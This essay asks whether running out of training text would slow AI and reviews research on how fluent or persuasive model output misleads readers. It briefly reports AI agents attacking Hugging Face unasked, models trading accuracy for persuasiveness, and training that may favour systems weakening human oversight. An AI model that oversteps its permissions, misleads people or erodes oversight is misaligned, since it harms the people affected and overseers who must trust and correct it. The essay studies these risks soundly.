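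*Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes a hypothesis that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several hard ones. If the effect requires surprise, prose that is smooth throughout would gain little credibility from its smoothness.

People who keep reading well-written nonsense might therefore learn to trust good prose less. That would take longer on the web than in a laboratory, because readers seldom find out which pages were wrong. These experiments varied colours and repetition rather than prose style, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

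### Confidence in a chatbot's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that more closely resembles using a chatbot. The researchers showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Most participants didn't know enough to judge the answer themselves, so they had to rely on the explanation.

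The researchers then calculated how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure was about 59 to 60 per cent for the participants and 75 to 78 per cent for the models' internal probabilities. Those probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers to trust that the models' explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, the short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest had about nine and gave no reasons. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with the shortest.

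People also trusted an answer much less when it was worded as "not sure" than when it was worded as sure, even though the answer was the same. This was the study's clearest effect of wording, and it is reasonable, since we normally take people at their word about how sure they are. Steyvers and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability. Participants' confidence then followed the model's accuracy more closely, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better. Wording can therefore help readers as well as mislead them, although approval training tends to reward a confident tone.

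The questions were unusually hard for the models, which answered only 50 to 63 per cent correctly, so the amount of overconfidence may not carry over to everyday use. People also rarely corrected the model, and that seems likely to carry over. When they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time.

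*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), with 1,364 participants, also found that people became more confident after seeing a model's answer, particularly when the model stated its own confidence. People can also place too much trust in other kinds of text. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using either a model's explanation or retrieved passages. When they judged a claim wrongly, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those who read the passages were more confident than those who read the explanation.

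### Political messages and conversations

If better writing made people readier to believe anything, larger models should be much more persuasive than small ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested this with 720 messages of roughly 150 to 250 words, written by 24 models on ten American policy issues. They recruited 25,982 people, some of whom read a message before giving their opinion. A message from a model of average size moved agreement by 5.8 percentage points. The fitted effect for a model with $N$ parameters was

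$$\text{effect} = 5.77 + 1.26 \, \ln\!\left(\frac{N}{37.9 \text{ billion}}\right)$$

Each doubling in model size adds about 0.9 points, so going from 1 to 2 billion parameters helps as much as going from 150 to 300 billion. One model with 7 billion parameters was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models of the time. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers who wrote messages for comparison.

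Hackenburg and colleagues then examined why larger models did better at all. Models were more persuasive when their messages were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not predict persuasiveness. Once the researchers allowed for those first three qualities, model size made no significant difference, and the best models already had perfect scores on them. The analysis was not planned in advance and deserves some caution, but it suggests that prose has to be coherent to persuade anyone, and that improving a short message further adds very little. Grossman's second premise was probably true of GPT-2 and is much weaker for models that already write well.

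*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Of the eight strategies tried, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended, appealing to a person's moral values and drawing out their own experiences, did worse than telling the model only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

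The same methods often made models less accurate. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The average conversation had fewer than six claims, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate. With the most persuasive combinations of model and method, there were 22 claims per conversation, of which about 30 per cent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate.

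The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times the pretraining computation would make a model 1.6 points more persuasive. That is less than half the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, which they believe to be equal in scale. A developer with no new training text could therefore still use post-training to make a model more persuasive, and less accurate.

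### AI against debaters and canvassers

An AI that persuades better than ordinary people might still not beat skilled persuaders, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how much each kind of partner changed people's agreement with a policy, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

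| Partner | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. The AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

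In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years, increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Participants were also paid to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and most political messages get less attention than that.

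### Wording or information

The 2026 experiments separate style from information better than the earlier ones. Limiting the AI's length and speed cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and made it 4.2 points less persuasive, even though people rated it 7.5 points more human-like. That result is a problem for an argument that treats human-like quality as the danger. The AI also used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, but neither difference explained why it was more persuasive.

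The number of claims is a better explanation, though not a complete one. Judging by the increase that Hackenburg and colleagues report, coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made 12. The researchers had told the AI to argue by providing information, so the results don't show how a chatbot would argue without that instruction.

"Information" here means claims that someone could check, and nobody in these conversations did much checking. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. So the empty text that persuades people is mostly specific and false. Vague phrases contain few checkable claims, and there is little evidence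 here that polishing them would make them persuasive.

### Workslop

Many office workers now receive documents that look finished but say little. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) named this material "workslop" in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*. BetterUp, which conducted the research with Stanford's Social Media Lab, defines it as AI-generated content that "looks good, but lacks substance". About 40 per cent of the 1,150 American desk workers they surveyed had received some in the past month. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4 per cent of the work they received, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) gives the example of health workers whose patients send them long AI-written diagnoses based on fitness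 tracker data.

BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem. A leaflet about the survey calls the causes solvable leadership failures, adds "That's what BetterUp is built for", and then describes the staff-development platform that the company sells. Fortune (2025) reports the best-known figure, an "invisible tax" of $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. But $186 a month for each of 10,000 people is $22 million a year. The $9 million total is correct only if the cost applies just to the 41 per cent who, according to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*, had received workslop. Workers themselves reported both the hours and the salaries behind the figure.

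Collins objects in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* that the survey didn't compare AI work with work done without AI. People wrote bad reports long before ChatGPT, and those who now send workslop might have sent something worse without AI. He also points out that the survey counted poor AI work that people noticed but not good AI work that helped them.

Respondents could report only the workslop they had recognized, so the survey can't show how often polish fools people. It does show that polish often fails to fool them. Fortune reports that more than half of the respondents were annoyed by workslop and that about half thought less of the colleague who sent it. They mainly lost time, nearly two hours per incident, which is a different harm from believing something false.

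### Polished prose in science

Scientific papers offer a better test, because reviewers judge them and the outcome is recorded. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimate that language models had modified up to 22 per cent of the text in computer science papers by September 2024. If writing well used to take care and time, reviewers could infer something about the work from the quality of the prose. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) warns of "polished mediocrity", in which a hasty study reads as confidently as a serious one and reviewers can no longer make that inference.

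Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They used word patterns in the abstracts to identify papers probably written with a model's help. They then compared the complexity of each paper's writing with whether a journal or conference had published it by June 2024. More complex writing went with a worse chance of publication among these papers, but a better chance among the others. Reviewers' scores on 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

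Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex language from a model often disguises weak work. Their evidence shows that complex language is no longer a reliable sign of quality, but it doesn't show that reviewers are fooled. They measure quality by the reviewers' own verdicts, and the reviewers marked these papers down. Any weak papers that did fool reviewers would count as good ones in the data. "Complexity" here also means long sentences and long words, so it measures how hard a text is to read, which is nearly the opposite of processing fluency. The study doesn't establish causation, and it probably misses authors who heavily edited a model's text.

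Even reviewers who aren't misled by good prose have more to read. Researchers who began using models posted 36 to 60 per cent more papers, depending on the archive. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing will rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would hurt good newcomers.

### Readers who check, and readers whom clear wording helps

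People have begun to recognize a chatbot's style. For *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), researchers asked adults and children which signs make a text seem AI-generated, and why someone might say a message "feels very chatgpt". *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* notes that experienced readers can sometimes pick up stronger signs of machine writing than detection software does. But recognizing the style may not protect readers from being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

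Checking would protect readers better, but a third of workers rarely check AI output before using it, according to a Resume Now poll of 1,012 employed Americans reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey*. The poll doesn't show whether they check less because errors have become rarer, as Bender assumes in comparing 95 per cent with 70. To test that, researchers would have to vary a chatbot's accuracy over many questions and watch whether its users stopped checking.

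Better wording can also help readers judge good content fairly. In the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, the increase in papers was largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43 to 89 per cent depending on the archive, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for researchers with European names in English-speaking countries. Names are a rough guide to a person's first language, and more papers are not necessarily better ones, but most likely writing in English had been holding many of these researchers back. A reader who dismissed the clumsy but correct answer about the Moon would also have made a mistake, and a model that only corrected the answer's grammar would have helped.

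## Would a slowdown be desirable?

Readers would be safer if a slowdown stopped models from becoming more convincing, but probably worse off if it stopped them from becoming more accurate. A shortage of text is more likely to hold back accuracy, because developers can keep making models more convincing without new text.

### A worked trade-off

The number of people a model misleads depends on how much it writes, how often it is wrong and how often people believe its errors:

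$$\text{readers misled} = \text{statements made} \times \text{share false} \times \text{share of those believed}$$

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements, each to a different reader. If 20 per cent are false and readers believe half of those, it misleads 100 people. Only 10 per cent of its successor's statements are false, but readers have come to trust it and believe 70 per cent of the false ones, so it misleads 70 people. The successor would have to be wrong about 14 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.7) to mislead as many people as the old model.

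A better model also attracts more users. If use triples, the successor misleads 210 people, more than twice as many as the old model, although each statement is less likely to mislead. Whether more people are misled overall depends on what the new users would otherwise have read. If they would have read 2,000 statements on web pages, with 15 per cent of them false and half of those believed, the web would have misled 150 of them, compared with 140 of them for the successor.

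| What changes | False | Believed | Misled | Misled if use triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 50% | 100 | 300 |
| Accuracy and believability rise | 10% | 70% | 70 | 210 |
| Only believability rises | 20% | 70% | 140 | 420 |
| Only accuracy rises | 10% | 50% | 50 | 150 |

Grossman hoped that a shortage would keep believability from rising, but the evidence on rare facts and on post-training suggests that it could stop accuracy from improving while believability kept rising. That would mislead twice as many people as an improvement in both. This is a bad case, not a forecast, because retrieval can supply facts that a model never learned.

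Use of language models would probably keep growing even if the models stopped improving. *The Data Wall is Important*, a blog post written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that better tools built around models of that quality would be enough to change the job market, and that the progress already made can't be undone.

The table leaves out the readers who learn something true. In experiments, people are poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, so suppose they believe both equally often. The old model then gives 400 people a true belief and 100 a false one. If it becomes more convincing but no more accurate, those numbers rise to 560 and 140. The extra 160 true beliefs outweigh the extra 40 false ones unless a typical falsehood does more than four times as much harm as a typical truth does good. A falsehood about a film's release date surely doesn't do that much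 harm, but one about the dose of a medicine easily could.

The table's figures are invented, and real ones can't simply replace them, because researchers have measured error rates mostly on questions chosen to be hard and belief mostly among paid participants. The table is therefore not a forecast.

### Who would gain and who would lose

In *Lost for words*, Grossman wonders drily whether paying "laid-off and struggling professional writers" to produce training text could be part of the plan. A shortage would raise the price of good text, but most of the money would probably go to the owners of large archives, because writers can't produce enough new text for pretraining.

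Publishers can also sell news, which developers have to keep buying because chatbots need up-to-date pages to answer questions about current events. OpenMined reports that some AI crawlers return to a page every few hours. So far, this has hurt many publishers. Chatbots often answer without credit or a link, so fewer people visit the original site and see its advertisements, and crawler traffic has knocked some sites offline. Publishers have responded by blocking crawlers, and some try to damage the models of developers who collect their work. A publisher that can block access can also charge for it, and a shortage of text would strengthen its bargaining position. But crude blocking also keeps out archivists and researchers.

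For speakers of languages with little text, the effects of a slowdown would depend largely on who pays for more text. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that China's government announced a plan in June 2026 to build checked training datasets by 2028 in fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance. The Chinese platforms WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers. Few small language communities have a government that could pay for anything similar to China's plan. Developers who ran short of English text might search harder in other languages, which would bring some of the diversity Grossman hoped for. But a developer looking for trillions of tokens has little commercial reason to collect a few billion from a small language.

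A slowdown would do little harm to people who use a model to translate or correct their writing in widely used languages, which today's models already handle well. It would do more harm to a nurse who needs a leaflet in a language with little training text, because the improvement she is waiting for might not come.

Companies that already hold a lot of data would gain most. According to OpenMined, about 80 per cent of GPT-3's training tokens came from Common Crawl, which anyone can download for free. A newcomer who needed private text would have to buy it or build a product that millions of people write into. OpenMined points to OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity, which have launched web browsers that could give them people's searches, clicks and shopping decisions. It warns that a handful of companies could end up controlling both the data and the models.

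A shortage of training text would make users' private messages more valuable, mostly to companies rather than to the users themselves. OpenMined expects companies to be tempted to use these messages for profiling and advertising, as social media platforms did, and thinks that persuasive, human-like chatbots would make manipulation easier. This worry is reasonable, and it weakens the case for welcoming a shortage as protection against persuasive AI. OpenMined also worries that useful data goes unused, such as health records that could improve treatment. If scarcity led hospitals to share records with proper safeguards, patients could benefit.

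### Does any delay buy time?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives people worried about the dangers of AI reasons not to welcome every delay. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody had a good plan for the extra time. Models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares trying to reduce their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

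He now believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, provided developers use the time for alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he has in mind, including better testing and research into what happens inside a model. He also wants the public to have time to deliberate.

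If he is right, the value of a delay depends on when it comes. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Epoch AI's central forecast is that public text will run out in 2028, so a shortage on that schedule would slow the field after 2027, the period he is most worried about.

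A text shortage could still delay progress by more than Amodei asks for. Scaling laws imply that, with a fixed stock of text, an improvement that would have taken two and a half years would take almost five. But this estimate covers only the gains from pretraining, and much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. Others doubt that cures will come so fast. If he is even partly right, some people will die in each year of delay who might have lived. He accepts a slowdown because he expects it to make AI safer. A shortage of training text would delay the same benefits without requiring anyone to do safety work, and the engineers it held up would have strong commercial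 reasons to look for more data.

### An accidental slowdown and a chosen one

Amodei proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then try to reach an agreement that included authoritarian states. Training would continue, but companies would have to take adequate time to make each model safe.

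Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws along these lines, including speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that Anthropic will begin with 14 days. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and says that this let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

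A lack of text could have delayed the training run by the same six weeks, but the staff would then probably have spent that time looking for text. Anthropic's account calls for some caution because the company counted the problems itself, problems can range from trivial to grave, and the company had sold shares to the public earlier that month. Six weeks is also much shorter than a year or two.

A slowdown of even a year or two may be too short. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that they are serious. Dario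 Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how much safety research remains to be done, which no one can measure well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, holds a similar view to Amodei's. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*, Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

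A deliberate slowdown is hard to agree on. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, but the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". A slowdown caused by a shortage of text would need no treaty or inspectors. It would also affect Chinese developers, perhaps more than others, because they have less text in their own language. That makes it attractive to people who want a slowdown but have given up on governments.

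The trouble with a slowdown caused by a text shortage is that nobody can choose what it affects. A law could restrict the use of models to write propaganda or improve other models, while leaving medical research alone. A shortage would most affect work that depends on rare knowledge, which includes a good deal of medicine and science. It would hardly hinder propagandists, since existing models already write coherent messages. It would also do little to slow the use of AI to build AI, because that work is largely programming, for which reinforcement learning needs little new prose.

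Developers are also finding ways round the shortage of text. An executive at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to Meta, Apple and DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026) that more than half of its training work now involves reinforcement learning. According to IEEE Spectrum, laboratories are investing billions in simulated environments where models practise tasks.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* considers what happens when models have learned all they can from people. (In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last.) Beyond human level, no human text is good enough to learn from, so AI would have to produce better data itself. Forethought expects this to slow the process without stopping it from accelerating, because every stage slows by about the same factor. Suppose three successive steps would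 have taken eight, four and two months, and the lack of human data doubles each of them. They now take 16, eight and four months, for a total of 28 months instead of 14, but each step is still twice as fast as the one before. More than half of the extra time comes in the first step, when the systems are weakest and, on Amodei's argument, least useful to study.

The assumption of an equal handicap may be wrong. If producing better data became harder with each generation, the lack of human text could end the acceleration. Forethought's argument also assumes that AI has already reached human level, whereas a shortage of public text could slow progress towards that level.

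### Would systems become harder to supervise?

A shortage might push developers away from training models to imitate people and towards training them by reward. Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, favour this change in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, though they concede that it brings risks. They argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that imitation could not take AI beyond human knowledge anyway. They conclude that future systems should learn mainly from experience, by acting and observing the results.

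Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs based on human work, then generated a hundred million more by practising with software that checks each step. It learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. They expect AI reasoning in general to become different from human reasoning too, since human language is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought.

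A supervisor can at least read the reasoning of a model that works in ordinary English, although that reasoning may not faithfully show how the model reached its answer. Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems "harder to interpret". They add that agents working towards long-term goals give people fewer chances to step in. A shortage of text that led to such systems would make AI less human-like, but probably not in a way that Grossman would welcome.

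They also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour. People could correct a badly chosen reward as its effects appeared. Physical experiments also take time, which may put a "natural brake" on self-improvement. The effect would be strong in drug development, where trials take years, and weak in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in moments.

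The plan to correct rewards as problems appear depends on people noticing the problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users' approval is a poor guide to how well they are overseeing a system. If people rely on agents and lose the habit of judging their work, training on users' approval will favour systems that make oversight worse. Using AI to rate AI, which many developers now do because it is cheaper, further weakens human oversight. The paper supports keeping human ratings only if someone regularly audits them against an independent measure of oversight.

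Training models with rewards from experience might reduce empty text. Silver and Sutton suggest that a language tutor's reward could come from the pupil's exam results instead of an expert's opinion of the lesson. This would not reward explanations that merely sound good, but it might reward a different fault, drilling the pupil on likely exam questions.

It is unclear how much of all this to blame on a shortage, because developers would be using reinforcement learning heavily even if they had unlimited text. A shortage would probably speed up the shift, which is a reason to doubt that running out of text would be a safe way to slow AI down, but not a reason to expect disaster.

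### Direct remedies for empty text

Developers can act on each term of the calculation without waiting for text to run out. Abstention, in which a model says it does not know, reduces the number of false statements. Suppose the old model, which makes 200 false statements in 1,000, learns to decline 200 questions, 120 of which it would have got wrong. It now makes 80 false statements. If readers believe half of them, it misleads 40 people, fewer than in any row of the table. It also gives 80 fewer correct answers. Even if people trusted this more careful model enough to believe 70 per cent of its errors, it would mislead only 56.

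OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models on SimpleQA suggests that abstaining can realistically reduce false statements, but it doesn't prevent vague ones. The reward also has to favour specific answers, because a developer who penalized only false statements could end up with a model that gives vague answers, such as that the Moon has a long relationship with the Earth.

Citations help readers tell which statements to disbelieve. If 25 of the 100 people misled by the old model had followed a link and found that the source contradicted the answer, the number misled would have fallen to 75. Links would also send readers back to the publishers that OpenMined says are losing traffic to chatbots. But many people don't check, and a model can invent a citation as easily as a fact. Before the user sees the answer, a program can confirm that the cited page exists and contains the quoted words,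 but deciding whether the page supports the claim is harder.

A provenance label records whether a person or a model wrote a text. It is most useful when the deception is about who wrote the text, as when a thousand model-written letters to a politician appear to come from a thousand voters. Labels could also help developers keep model-written pages out of their training sets. They are a weak defence against false claims, because propagandists will leave them off and a labelled message can be as persuasive as an unlabelled one.

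Bender, Gebru and their co-authors wanted developers to curate and document their training sets and, as Grossman notes in *Lost for words*, to tailor them to the setting where people will use the model. A hospital's chatbot could then learn from current clinical guidance, and an outside expert could look up what was in its training set. Curation has to include judging the content, since the usual quality filters score unreliable news as highly as reliable news. Curation also can't control what a model later learns from rewards, so the documentation would need to cover who or what scored the answers and whether a confident guess received a higher reward than "I don't know".
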